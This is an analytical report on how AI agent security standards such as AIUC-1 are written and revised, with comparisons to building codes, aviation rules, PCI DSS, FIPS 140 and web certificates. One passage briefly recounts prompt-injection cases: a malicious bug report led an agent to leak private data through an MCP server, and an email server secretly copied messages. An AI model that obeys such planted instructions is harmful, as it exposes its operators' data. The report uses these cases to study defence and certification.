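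Some of the assumptions behind the recommendation hold less well for agent vendors. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty, that they know more about safety practices than anyone else, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They accept that more detailed rules might be better if these assumptions fail. They also limit their proposal to frontier developers and favour lighter oversight for most other AI systems. A ten-person company that sells a coding agent built on someone else's model may have no safety researchers, and it could lose a large customer over an uncertain audit result. For such a vendor, a clear list of settings could be both cheaper and safer than a principle.

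Requirements do not always become more detailed over time. Schuett and colleagues cite US nuclear regulation, which began with specific requirements for power plants. These were burdensome and did not prevent serious accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island, and the regulator began moving towards principles in the 1990s.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed construction rules with a code that stated the results a building had to achieve. One clause required roofs and exterior walls to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage. Builders could follow a published "acceptable solution" or show that an alternative met the code. Local councils judged compliance, and private certifiers could compete with them for the work.

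During the 1990s, builders in New Zealand put up thousands of houses with smooth, sealed cladding and little or no roof overhang. Water that got behind the cladding couldn't drain or evaporate, and the timber frames rotted. In 2009, PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

Peter May's *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003) attributes the failure to weak accountability. The regime gave builders and certifiers more discretion without making sure anyone would answer for how they used it. He concludes that performance-based regulation needs a balance between flexibility and control that suits the circumstances.

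The code also required cladding to last 15 years. No one could observe that on the day a house was finished, so certifiers had to predict it, and because they competed for builders' business, they had little reason to be pessimistic. An auditor who accepts a vendor's argument that its agent won't leak credentials is making the same kind of prediction under similar commercial pressure. Rot and stolen credentials can both go unnoticed for a long time, so the evidence that would expose a bad assessor arrives late.

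Purpose-level wording was only partly to blame, though. In 1998 the authorities accepted a timber standard that allowed builders to use untreated framing, which rots much faster when wet. One of the published solutions specifically permitted this. When New Zealand replaced the Act in 2004, it kept the purpose-level code but ended private certification, introduced licences for builders, and published much more detailed solutions for cladding. In effect, the government decided that the purposes had been right but that the judgement and detail used to apply them had been inadequate.

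### Small aircraft in the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made a similar change to Part 23, its airworthiness rules for small aeroplanes, but with much tighter control over who decides what complies. The old rules had accumulated design details over decades. Manufacturers often had to negotiate "special conditions" with the FAA for new technologies that the rules didn't cover.

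Spins are a good example. The old text required a typical single-engine aeroplane to recover from a one-turn spin within one further turn. The new text requires that such an aeroplane not have a tendency to depart controlled flight inadvertently. Many fatal spins begin too close to the ground for recovery, so an aeroplane that resists entering a spin may protect its occupants better than one that recovers well. Although the old requirement measured performance, it measured recovery instead of spin resistance, so manufacturers with a better way to protect occupants needed an exception.

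The FAA left the means of compliance to documents outside its regulations. Most come from ASTM International, a private standards body whose light aircraft committee includes manufacturers and regulators. Committee members can revise an ASTM standard without changing federal regulations. An applicant may also propose its own method. The FAA must accept either kind of method before the applicant can rely on it. New Zealand's system had no equally strong central check on the alternatives that certifiers approved.

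The reform was slow. An advisory committee began work in 2011, and in 2013 Congress passed a law requiring a final rule by 15 December 2015. The FAA published it a year late, on 30 December 2016, and it took effect on 30 August 2017. The FAA accepted the first set of ASTM standards as means of compliance in May 2018, nearly seven years after the committee started. Someone still has to write the detail that a rule leaves out, and a manufacturer can do little with a statement of purpose until it knows what evidence the FAA will accept.

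The new structure allows designs that the old text obstructed, including electric propulsion, and manufacturers no longer need a special condition simply because a rule was written for piston engines. But it has not covered every new design. In 2022 the FAA decided to certify winged air taxis that take off vertically as a special class, although it borrowed many of the Part 23 requirements for them. The effect on safety is hard to measure, because most small aeroplanes in service predate the reform and a new type takes years to develop. The FAA can accept a new method without changing the law, which is encouraging for agent standards. Seven years of preparation would be impractical for agents, but a standard with a single author, like AIUC-1, would not need most of that time.

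### Two routes to one objective in PCI DSS

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to organisations that store, process or transmit card data. The PCI Security Standards Council, which five card companies founded in 2006, maintains the standard. Version 4.0 states an objective for most requirements and offers two ways to meet it.

Requirement 8.6.2 would apply to a coding agent that works on payment systems. The defined route forbids hard-coding passwords for certain application and system accounts in scripts, configuration files or custom source code, and specifies that the assessor should test this by interviewing staff and examining procedures and files. The stated objective is that unauthorised people cannot use these passwords. On the customised route, a firm could leave a password in a configuration file if it showed that another control made a stolen copy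 useless, for example by tying the account to a single machine.

The customised route takes considerable work. The firm documents how its control operates and how it meets the objective. It then carries out a targeted risk analysis, in which it describes the harm the requirement is meant to prevent and explains why the control protects at least as well as the defined route. Senior management must approve the analysis, and the firm must repeat it at least every twelve months. The firm also tests the control and monitors whether it still works. An assessor reviews this material, designs tests for that particular control, runs them and records the results. An assessor who helped to design the control must not test it.

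A firm can use the defined route for some requirements and the customised route for others. Compensating controls, which existed in earlier versions, are part of the defined route. They are for firms that have a legitimate technical or business reason for not meeting a requirement as written. A firm can choose the customised route without such a reason.

The Council does not allow customisation everywhere. Firms may not keep sensitive authentication data, such as the security code printed on a card, after a payment has been authorised. The Council is confident enough in this simple ban to rule out other ways of protecting the data. Firms must also have an approved vendor scan their internet-facing systems at least once every three months, with no customised alternative, because the Council wants comparable results from an outsider. A standard for coding agents could also rule out alternatives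 for a few requirements, perhaps including a ban on giving the agent production passwords it doesn't need.

The Council gave firms a long time to adapt.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2022 | The Council publishes version 4.0 |
| 31 March 2024 | The previous version, 3.2.1, retires |
| June 2024 | The Council publishes version 4.0.1, with corrections and clarifications but no new requirements |
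| 31 December 2024 | Version 4.0 retires |
| 31 March 2025 | Fifty-one of the new requirements become mandatory, after three years as recommended practice |

In Kaplow's terms, PCI DSS specifies the detail once for the common case and calls for individual judgement only where a firm has an unusual system or a better idea. The firm that wants flexibility bears most of its cost, which makes the customised route expensive for small firms. Firms that assess themselves by questionnaire cannot use it at all, and since most merchants are small enough to do so, the route can only serve a minority. There seems to be no public count of the firms that have used it, nor any comparison of how often customised and defined controls fail, so less is known about its results than about its design.

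It also solves only half the problem of obsolescence. The customised route lets a firm replace a named safeguard with a better one without waiting for a new version, but a firm can still pass on the defined route with a named safeguard that has become too weak to achieve the objective. For the coding agent, a vendor with a strong new design could avoid a pointless filter, but a vendor with an outdated filter could keep it until the Council changed the text. The owner of an agent standard could prevent this by making the objective binding on both routes, though vendors that follow the defined route would lose some certainty.

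### Principles Based Assurance

The NCSC's Principles Based Assurance applies purpose-level assessment to whole products. Assessors from NCSC-approved security firms examine specific claims about how the vendor designs, builds, delivers and maintains the product, instead of working through a fixed checklist. They grade each claim as met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption. This method resembles the purpose column of the table on credentials, but it splits the argument into claims small enough to judge one at a time.

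In November 2026 the British company FIOR announced an assessment of its AI Gateway, which identifies AI agents, controls their permissions and blocks unauthorised actions. Biometric Update reports that the security firm NCC Group assessed 72 claims and found none unmet. It recorded one doubt, because FIOR had not shown that people with disabilities could install, use and maintain the product securely. FIOR's chief executive said the process took less than six months. Schellman says an AIUC-1 audit takes four to eight weeks, though the two assessments cover different things.

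The four grades improve on a simple pass or fail because a buyer can see where evidence was lacking. The doubt about accessibility also suggests that the assessors didn't accept everything FIOR told them. Still, one assessment of a willing vendor cannot show how reliably the method catches insecure products. A better trial would give several assessors the same versions of a product, some with hidden faults, and compare their grades.

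Assessors tested whether the gateway can protect itself, not whether it stops every kind of harmful agent behaviour, so the assessment does not show that the gateway can control agents. FIOR says that no information leaves the customer's organisation, but the assessment report records outbound connections to a control system that FIOR hosts and does not specify what data they carry. A buyer who wants to keep credentials from leaking would need to know what that data is, and can't learn it from the figure "72 claims assessed". The assessment applies only to version 26.2 of the gateway and is not a certification.

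### Where today's AI standards stand

Trout and colleagues, three of whom work for AIUC, place four AI documents on a range from prescriptive to abstract, using hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as a test case.

| Document | How it deals with hallucinations | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Names safeguards, such as citations for users and filters that check answers against source material; also requires a pass in third-party tests | Quarterly |
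| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, with its profile for generative AI | Names the risk and recommends safeguards, all voluntary | Every few years |
| STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance | Covers them only through a general control on checking outputs | Unknown |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Doesn't mention them; requires organisations to define and document how they verify and validate systems | Probably about every five years |

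The order would change with a different risk. Trout and colleagues rate STAR for AI as very detailed on technical safeguards overall, yet it has no dedicated control for hallucinations because its focus is cybersecurity. A buyer who reads that a standard is "prescriptive" still has to check whether that is true for the risk that matters to them. This supports Schuett and colleagues' decision to judge specificity one requirement at a time.

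AIUC-1 requires both a named safeguard and a measured result. This protects buyers if either one is flawed, since a vendor can't pass with a filter that doesn't work, or with a good test score but no filter. But a vendor whose agent avoids false statements by some better method may have to install the filter anyway. A customised route like the one in PCI DSS would help such vendors, provided they still had to pass the third-party tests.

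Insurers have their own reasons to prefer detailed requirements. Trout and colleagues note that a standard can turn vague guidance into clear targets for policyholders, and that failing to meet it can give an insurer grounds to refuse a claim. An insurer can show a breach much more easily when the policyholder has switched off a named safeguard than when two experts disagree about whether the agent was "adequately protected". But a detailed standard could hurt a policyholder who replaced an outdated safeguard with a better one and then had to argue about whether it still complied.

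According to Trout and colleagues, the specific requirements in an AI standard must either change as fast as the technology or remain abstract, with phrases such as "state of the art" that give users and auditors little guidance. Part 23 and PCI DSS suggest that a standard can partly avoid this choice by keeping its purposes stable and attaching more detailed methods to them. A coding-agent standard could require for many years that outsiders must not be able to act with the operator's authority. It could also list accepted ways to achieve this, date each entry and withdraw those that attackers had learned to defeat. Someone would still have to judge each new method against the purpose, and vendors would need to know how long they could rely on an old one.

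## How do today's agent standards revise themselves?

AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter, a pace that Sensiba attributes to new agent capabilities, new research and real-world incidents. Most other documents on agents come from more established bodies, but almost none of them leads to a certificate for a particular agent.

### AIUC-1 in 2026

In January, AIUC clarified existing requirements and added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. Some safeguards designed for text work badly in speech. For instance, a caller can't click the citations that a chatbot could show beside its answer. AIUC also added labels for evidence and a questionnaire for deciding what an audit covers, according to *AIUC-1*, a page on an unofficial security wiki. Vendors still pick what to submit, a weakness that Zeltser pointed out, but the questionnaire can make their choices visible.

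The April revision covered how agents connect to other systems. Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic released in November 2024. A program called an MCP server offers the agent tools, such as one for searching a company's bug reports. Whoever runs the server can see what the agent sends and influence what it reads. CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026* reports that on 15 April AIUC updated or added 14 requirements and 23 controls, and that buyers will now check more closely whether interfaces are approved, identities verified, actions logged and third parties monitored. AIUC also made it mandatory to monitor third parties' access.

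Suppose the coding agent uses an outside firm's MCP server to read bug reports. Under rules of this kind, an auditor would ask who approved the server, how it verifies which agent is calling, whether each call is logged, and who would notice if the firm began collecting source code. An auditor who looked only at the agent's own settings could miss all of this.

Fourteen requirements is a lot for one revision. Lovable counted 51 in the whole standard in July, so if the total was similar in April, AIUC added or changed more than a quarter of them. But a vendor can't estimate its extra work from the count alone, because the count combines new duties with edits to old ones, and an edit can be anything from a corrected word to a stricter test.

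AIUC's July changes focused on coding agents and addressed credential leakage and secure code. The two risks need different tests. Testers can use a dummy password to detect a leak while the agent is working. Insecure code does its damage later, perhaps after it reaches a customer, so testers have to examine the code the agent wrote as well as how the agent behaved. Lovable announced its certificate the same month.

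AIUC set 15 October for the next revision. A three-month cycle limits how much consultation can precede each version. A six-week comment period would take up nearly half of it, and the twenty weeks that ISO allows for voting are longer than the whole cycle. AIUC relies instead on a standing group, the AIUC-1 consortium, which Schellman (2026) reported had more than 60 security leaders in February. Schellman also named the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, as partners in developing the standard. The security leaders come from Fortune 500 companies, which mostly buy agents or build them for their own use. They can quickly tell AIUC what worries large customers, but a ten-person vendor would probably raise different objections, especially about cost.

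### Four revisions in the life of one certificate

According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a certificate lasts twelve months, and the agent must undergo technical tests at least every three months to keep it valid. With quarterly revisions, four new versions of the standard appear during each certificate's term. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced its certificate on 6 May 2026. If the certificate runs from that date and AIUC keeps to its schedule, the year looks like this:

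| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | Certificate begins |
| July 2026 | First revision |
| By 6 August 2026 | First retest |
| October 2026 | Second revision |
| By 6 November 2026 | Second retest |
| January 2027 | Third revision |
| By 6 February 2027 | Third retest |
| April 2027 | Fourth revision |
| By 6 May 2027 | Renewal |

The twelve-month and three-month periods don't determine which version of the standard the agent must meet between audits. Renewal requires a new audit, so the agent must presumably meet the version in force at that time. For the retests, there are three possibilities.

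AIUC could hold the agent to the version named on its certificate until renewal. The vendor would know its obligations for a year, but by the end of that year the certificate would be four versions behind the current standard.

AIUC could instead apply new requirements at the next retest if a test can check them, and leave the rest until renewal. This fits the division of labour best, because AIUC runs the tests itself. A coding agent certified in May would then face new tests for credential leakage in August, but nobody would check a new requirement about the vendor's review procedures until the following May.

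On the strictest reading, a certificate counts only if it matches the latest version. This is the rule at the top level of the wiki's own scale for rating organisations, which requires certification against "the most recent quarterly refresh". A certificate from 6 May would stop qualifying in mid-July, after about ten weeks. Fin says a first certification takes four to ten weeks, so a vendor that repeated the whole process for every version could spend most of the year being audited.

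The choice affects how much a buyer can infer from the certificate. Suppose AIUC holds agents to the old version until renewal and vendors' renewal dates are spread evenly over the year. The share of valid certificates on the latest version would rise from zero just after a revision to a quarter just before the next, averaging one in eight. At most times, five versions would be in circulation, and a new requirement would take six months on average to reach each certified agent. The buyer therefore needs the version number as well as the expiry date.

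An agent's certification date also affects how current its retests are. An agent certified on 6 May has retest deadlines about three weeks after each revision, so testers have time to include the new material. An agent certified on 10 April has deadlines on 10 July and 10 October, a few days before the revisions. If its vendor always waits for the deadline, each retest will use a version of the standard that is nearly three months old. AIUC could prevent this by requiring a retest within a fixed period after each revision, but its testers would then have to retest every certified agent in that period.

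Holders often cite how many tests their agents went through. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 for a platform it certified in August, while ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, reports 5,835 across 14 categories of risk. Even 5,835 tests, or about 417 per category if spread evenly, is a modest number for detecting changes from quarter to quarter. If an agent's failure rate in one category doubled from 1% to 2%, testers would expect about four failures in the first round and eight in the second. But an agent that hadn't changed would show a rise of four or more about one time in ten by chance, so one or two of the 14 categories would probably show such a rise every quarter. Retests of this size can reveal a serious new weakness, but they will miss a gradual decline unless AIUC pools results over several quarters.

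### The arrangement with the AICPA

In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) on an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 19 October 2026). The two organisations describe the certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from such systems. The AICPA maintains the criteria for SOC 2, a type of report in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over its information systems. Many corporate buyers already ask software vendors for a SOC 2 report.

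The AICPA's new AI assurance product combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as launched, but the Journal of Accountancy, which the AICPA helps publish, says it is still in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027. A vendor that needs a certificate this year can't rely on this product.

The SOC 2 criteria change much more slowly than AIUC's standard. The current criteria date from 2017. In 2022, the AICPA revised only the "points of focus", which are examples that help a company and its auditor apply the criteria. It is now proposing a further update. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, about eleven weeks after the announcement (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*), whereas AIUC has thirteen weeks for a whole revision.

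Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 raises a practical problem. A Type 2 SOC 2 report, the more demanding kind, covers how controls worked over a period, often up to a year, and the accountant needs fixed criteria to judge them against. If AIUC-1 changes four times during that year, the accountant could apply the version in force at the start, which is outdated by the end, or switch versions partway through, which makes the report harder to read. For the coding agent, a log that satisfied the rules in January might lack a field that became mandatory in April. The accountant would have to decide whether the missing field counts as a failure for the whole year, only from April on, or not at all.

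The arrangement could also ease the shortage of auditors. Schellman received its authorisation in February 2026, and when Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on 4 November, it still described itself as one of only a few. AIUC had given Sensiba provisional accreditation in the summer, then observed its audit of Cresta, a company that sells AI for customer service. An auditor that takes several months to qualify has to learn at least one new version of the standard in that time. The AICPA can reach far more accountants than AIUC could train alone, but they too would need to keep up with the quarterly changes.

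The AICPA's involvement also gives AIUC-1 some of the outside authority it has lacked. How much it gives depends on whether the AICPA gets any say over the text, because accountants can apply a poor requirement rigorously and independently.

### Slower documents with more authority

ISO/IEC 42001 appeared in December 2023. Under ISO's five-year rule, its committee must begin a review by about the end of 2028, by which time a standard revised every quarter would have had twenty new versions. The slow schedule matters less for ISO/IEC 42001 than it would for AIUC-1, because ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard that requires certified organisations to reassess their AI risks themselves, at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. If the firm that runs the coding agent does this well, it will add planted bug reports to its list of risks long before the committee meets, but if it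 does this badly, the auditor has no specific safeguard in the standard to check for.

The first version of the AI Controls Matrix, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in July 2025, listed 243 control objectives in 18 areas, far more than the number of requirements in AIUC-1. Version 1.1 comes with separate guidance for different roles, so the vendor of a coding agent and the company that trained its model can each see what applies to them. The Cloud Security Alliance requires application providers to review their audit policies "at least annually, or upon significant changes". Auditors of model providers should check that the provider's policies specify which changes trigger an audit, such as model updates, retraining or a new context of use. An annual review alone would be too slow for agents, so most of the protection depends on which changes the provider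 counts as significant.

Under the matrix, auditors should also confirm that audit steps, such as security scans before deployment, are part of the software release process. This is useful for agents that change every week, because the results of a check that runs with every release can't be a year behind the product. But the check will cover only the same problems until someone updates it.

Companies can use the matrix in the association's STAR for AI programme. At the first level they publish a self-assessment, and at the second they also need an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A buyer would learn more about the vendor's controls from this than from the ISO certificate alone, but would not necessarily learn how a particular agent behaves under attack.

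NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes its three priorities as industry-led standards, community-developed open-source protocols, and research on agent security. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on agent identity and authorisation by 2 April. Thirteen days after the second deadline, AIUC published its own revision on agent identity. AIUC could move that fast because it answers to fewer people. Anyone could respond to NIST, whose eventual guidance will probably influence many standards besides its own.

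NIST is also working on control overlays for AI. An overlay adapts controls from an existing catalogue to one kind of system. The catalogue is SP 800-53, which US federal agencies must use to secure their information systems. SP 800-53 already has a control on least privilege, for example, so an overlay for agents could explain how to apply that control to a coding agent's tools. In a concept paper from August 2025, NIST proposed five overlays, including one for single agents and another for systems of several agents.

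This method makes revision easier because NIST can adapt a catalogue that auditors already know instead of starting over. NIST has also changed the catalogue quickly before. On 6 June 2025, a presidential order required it to add guidance on deploying software updates safely. NIST proposed the changes in July, took comments for two weeks and published them on 27 August, less than twelve weeks after the order, which is as fast as AIUC. But the task was narrow, NIST had a deadline, and it could draw on long practice with software updates that doesn't exist for agent identity.

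Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's risks before deployment, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users act responsibly. The authority calls the framework a living document and has invited feedback and case studies. Readers can therefore propose changes, but they can't tell from this when to expect the next version.

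The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published a risk-management profile for agentic AI in February 2026. A profile adapts a general framework to a particular technology, and this one follows the structure of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The centre published its earlier profile, for general-purpose AI, in November 2023 and the next version fourteen months later, in January 2025. A research centre can discuss risks that nobody knows how to test for yet, such as several agents working together against their operator's wishes, but such risks would be hard to include in a standard that leads to a certificate.

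| Document | Pace of revision | Authority | What an outsider can certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Every three months | A private company, now with the AICPA as a partner | A specific deployment of an agent |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Review at least every five years | International standards bodies and accredited certifiers | An organisation's management of AI |
| AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI | Version 1.0 in July 2025, then 1.1 | An industry association | A vendor's AI controls, partly through ISO/IEC 42001 |
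| NIST's agent initiative and overlays | Still developing its first guidance for agents | A US government agency; voluntary for companies | Nothing |
| Singapore's framework | First version in January 2026 | A government agency; voluntary | Nothing |
| Berkeley profile | First version in February 2026 | A university research centre | Nothing |

A buyer who wants evidence about one agent has little choice but AIUC-1, even though its text has the least outside authority of the standards here that lead to a certificate. The documents do influence each other. AIUC publishes "crosswalks", tables that match its requirements to those of other frameworks. The wiki lists nine, including ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix. Crosswalks help a vendor reuse evidence it collected for another audit, but they also create work with each revision, because a change to either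 document can break a match. If a crosswalk lists a log as satisfying two standards and AIUC then requires an extra field, the vendor may still meet the other standard but fail AIUC-1.

### What prompts a change, and does it help?

AIUC's 2026 revisions mostly made its standard longer or stricter. AIUC added voice controls in January, tightened the rules on third parties in April and covered new risks from coding agents in July. In April, it counted what it had "updated or added" but gave no figure for removals. Such growth isn't surprising in a young standard with gaps to fill. But if this pattern continues, each audit will cost more than the last, and vendors will have to maintain some safeguards after better ones have replaced them.

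New products seem to explain the timing of AIUC's revisions best. ElevenLabs was the first voice AI company to earn the certificate, and Lovable was the first coding-agent platform, so AIUC extended its standard to each kind of product at about the time it began certifying that kind. This is reasonable because a company with a real product can show AIUC which requirements make no sense, and an auditor needs suitable requirements before examining the product. Extending the standard also brings AIUC new customers. But if no vendor has brought a certain kind of agent to AIUC, that kind may wait longer for suitable requirements, even if it is riskier.

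Incidents and research probably contributed to the April revision, but after a long delay. In May 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs showed that a malicious bug report in a public GitHub project could make an agent leak data from private projects through GitHub's MCP server. In September 2025, researchers at Koi Security found an MCP server for sending email that secretly sent its developer a copy of every message. AIUC's revision on MCP came about eleven months after the first finding and seven after the second. AIUC-1 already required tests against malicious instructions, so it may have covered part of the danger before the revision. Even with quarterly revision, two or three versions can appear before AIUC notices a problem and agrees on a remedy.

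The July changes on credentials came a few weeks before Novee demonstrated an attack on three major coding agents in August, so they can't have been a response to it. That counts in AIUC's favour, but the changes didn't need much foresight, because Invariant Labs had published a similar attack more than a year earlier.

No outcome data yet link certification to fewer agent failures. Test results only cover test conditions, and certificate holders report the number of tests an agent faced more often than what happened once customers were using it. Serious failures are also rare, so any effect of certification would be hard to detect quickly. If 2% of uncertified agents have a serious incident each year and certification halves that rate, a study would need about 2,300 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

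Even a large difference between certified and uncertified organisations could be misleading. The UK government says that organisations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, its basic security scheme, make 92% fewer insurance claims. Some of that may be due to the controls, but organisations that seek a certificate probably took security more seriously to begin with. The same would be true of agent vendors that volunteer for thousands of hostile tests.

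AIUC's schedule could eventually provide a fairer comparison. If certificate holders meet new requirements only at renewal, some must comply within weeks of a revision while others have most of a year. The deadline depends largely on the date of their first audit, not on how careful the holders are. AIUC could compare incidents in the two groups, and as an insurer it will see at least the losses that its policyholders claim. It would need many more certified agents than it is likely to have now, and it would have to publish the results even if a revision made no difference.

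## What happened when security certificates were tied to successive versions?

AIUC's standard changes while certificates issued under the old text are still valid, a problem other certifiers have had for decades. The payment card industry dealt with it by giving firms three years' warning of most new requirements. Certifiers of encryption software, websites, power companies and small British businesses have used other methods, with different failures.

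### Encryption modules and the end of FIPS 140-2

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data, signs it or generates keys. It can be a chip, a device or a software library. US federal agencies must use modules that meet NIST's FIPS 140 standard. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), accredited laboratories test each module, and a programme that NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reviews the results and issues the certificate. Agencies enforce the standard through their purchasing. NIST wrote on an archived copy of the same page, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2020), that it treats data protected by unvalidated cryptography as if it were unencrypted.

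In May 2019 NIST (2019) announced version 140-3 to replace 140-2, which dated from 2001. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, NIST began accepting modules under the new version in September 2020 and stopped accepting new ones under the old version in April 2022. All remaining 140-2 certificates would move to a "historical" list on 21 September 2026. NIST lets agencies use modules on that list only in existing systems.

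Six years of overlap seems generous, especially as NIST saw few major technical changes between the versions. The new version mostly refers to the 2012 edition of an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. That edition was fourteen years old by the time it became the only option, although NIST can update it through supplements.

The problem was the queue for validation, where NIST already reported a "significant backlog" in September 2020, just before the first submissions under the new version. In 2024 it planned interim validations to clear the backlog. By then only 19 modules had completed validation under 140-3, according to the consultancy Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*.

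A module can spend most of its time in the queue before anyone starts reviewing it. The open-source project sec-certs, which tracks the public list of pending modules, shows an Intel module on the list for at least 341 days, 250 of them before a review began (*FIPS 140 MIP entry*). It also lists a Fortinet module that waited 183 days and then spent another 111 in "coordination". In March 2026, six months before the deadline, NIST announced that it had stopped taking applications from new test laboratories because the validation programme lacked the resources to assess them (*Pause in Acceptance of Accreditation Applications for NVLAP CST LAP*). The pause made some sense, because more laboratories would have sent more reports to the same reviewers.

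FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, counted 285 modules in review and 234 in laboratory testing in July 2026, while 614 vendors had full 140-3 certification. Cloud providers whose new module was still in the queue could switch to another module that already had a 140-3 certificate, stay on the old one, or move to the new one before it was certified. They had to track either of the last two choices as an open vulnerability. FedRAMP said it "cannot and will not help" providers choose.

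The old certificates became historical on 21 September (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). This changed a module's status on a list and didn't disable anything, but a provider that kept its old module now had to treat it as a known risk. On 30 November, NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) had 181 entries. If FedRAMP's July figure of 285 counts the same list, the queue had shrunk by more than a third. Four storage products from SK hynix had been pending since 2025, but NIST doesn't begin a review until the laboratory has paid a fee, so NIST may not have caused the delay.

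The queue also delayed the use of better cryptography. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, looked for validated modules with new algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. The widely used library OpenSSL included them from April 2025, and its certificate followed about 19 months later. In December 2026, 23 of the 854 records under 140-3 covered at least one of the two main algorithms. The module for the programming language Go was validated faster. Its maintainer, Geomys, shipped it with Go 1.26 in February 2026, and the certificate's expiry date implies that NIST issued it about nine months later. By then browsers had been using post-quantum key exchange for some time, while customers who had to use validated modules were still waiting.

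### A certified flaw or an uncertified fix

A FIPS certificate covers an exact version of a module. When the maker fixes a flaw, the flawed version is still certified but the fixed version isn't yet. This is unlikely to be rare. In Help Net Security's *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (2026), the researcher Mariia Bakhtina says about six in ten of the vulnerabilities her team matched to certified products, excluding smartcards, became public after certification. Most of her team's data come from Common Criteria, a separate international scheme, so the share for FIPS 140 could differ.

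Federal agencies must use validated modules and also patch their software, and sometimes they cannot do both. In January 2025, FedRAMP (2025) set out how cloud providers should handle this conflict. A provider decides in advance whether it will normally follow the "update stream", which has the latest fixes whether or not NIST has validated them, or the "validated module stream", which has only validated versions. FedRAMP generally prefers the update stream. If an update would remove a known vulnerability, the provider must install it promptly where feasible, even if it has not been validated. The provider must also keep evidence that new major versions go to the validation programme within six months of release.

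The old module may still be safer for a provider that has already blocked the attack by other means, because a hurried patch can contain mistakes that a laboratory would have caught. Providers can reduce that risk by rerunning NIST's automated tests of the algorithms on every release, and FedRAMP strongly prefers algorithms that have passed them.

In response, Bouncy Castle (2025), which produces an encryption library, began in August 2025 to offer patches for its certified modules, describing them as permissible as long as the cryptographic functions stayed unchanged. FedRAMP's policy is looser, because it generally favours the update even when the tested functions have changed. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) makes the update stream of a validated module a standard category that providers document. The new rules are due to apply from 1 January 2027, with a grace period until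 June. FedRAMP's *Using Cryptographic Modules*, written for a pilot of a simpler authorisation process, goes further and in some cases doesn't explicitly require validated modules.

FedRAMP's policy is hard to reconcile with NIST's position that unvalidated cryptography is equivalent to no cryptography, although FedRAMP consulted NIST on it. For cloud services, a certificate for an earlier version is now evidence about the maker, and the buyer relies on the maker not to break what the laboratory tested.

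NIST is meanwhile trying to shorten the wait for certificates by automating parts of validation (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026). If a patched module could get its certificate in days, providers would rarely have to choose between a patched module and a certified one.

### Website certificates that run out in weeks

A website certificate is a file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real owner of a web address. It doesn't show that the site is secure or honest. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files, and the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of issuers and browser makers, sets the rules. A change needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes and more than half of the browser makers'. The forum's *Ballot 193* (2017) cut the maximum life of a certificate from 39 months to 825 days.

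Two years later Google proposed to cut the maximum certificate lifetime to about thirteen months. All seven browser makers and other software suppliers voted yes, but issuers voted 20 to 11 against, so CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) failed. In early 2020 Apple announced that, starting that September, Safari would reject new certificates that lasted longer than 398 days, and Google and Mozilla followed. Issuers couldn't sell certificates that Safari rejected, so the limit became 398 days in practice despite the vote.

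Browser makers can also stop trusting an issuer altogether. In 2024 the issuer Entrust found that it had issued about 26,000 certificates with a required field missing, and was slow to withdraw them. In June, Google cited a pattern of such failures and announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that autumn. Existing certificates would work until they expired, so thousands of websites did not have to replace theirs urgently. Google could allow this because the last of the old certificates would expire in little more than a year.

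Expiry also limits how long an old practice can survive a rule change. An issuer may reuse an earlier check that a customer controls a web address. If it may do so for *R* days and certificates last *L* days, an old practice can survive for up to *R* + *L* days after the Forum bans it. In 2019 both figures were 825 days, for a total of about four and a half years, which the sponsors of the failed ballot complained about.

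| Certificates issued from | Longest life (*L*) | Longest reuse of a domain check (*R*) | Longest survival of an old practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 825 days | 825 days | 1,650 days |
| Late 2021 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

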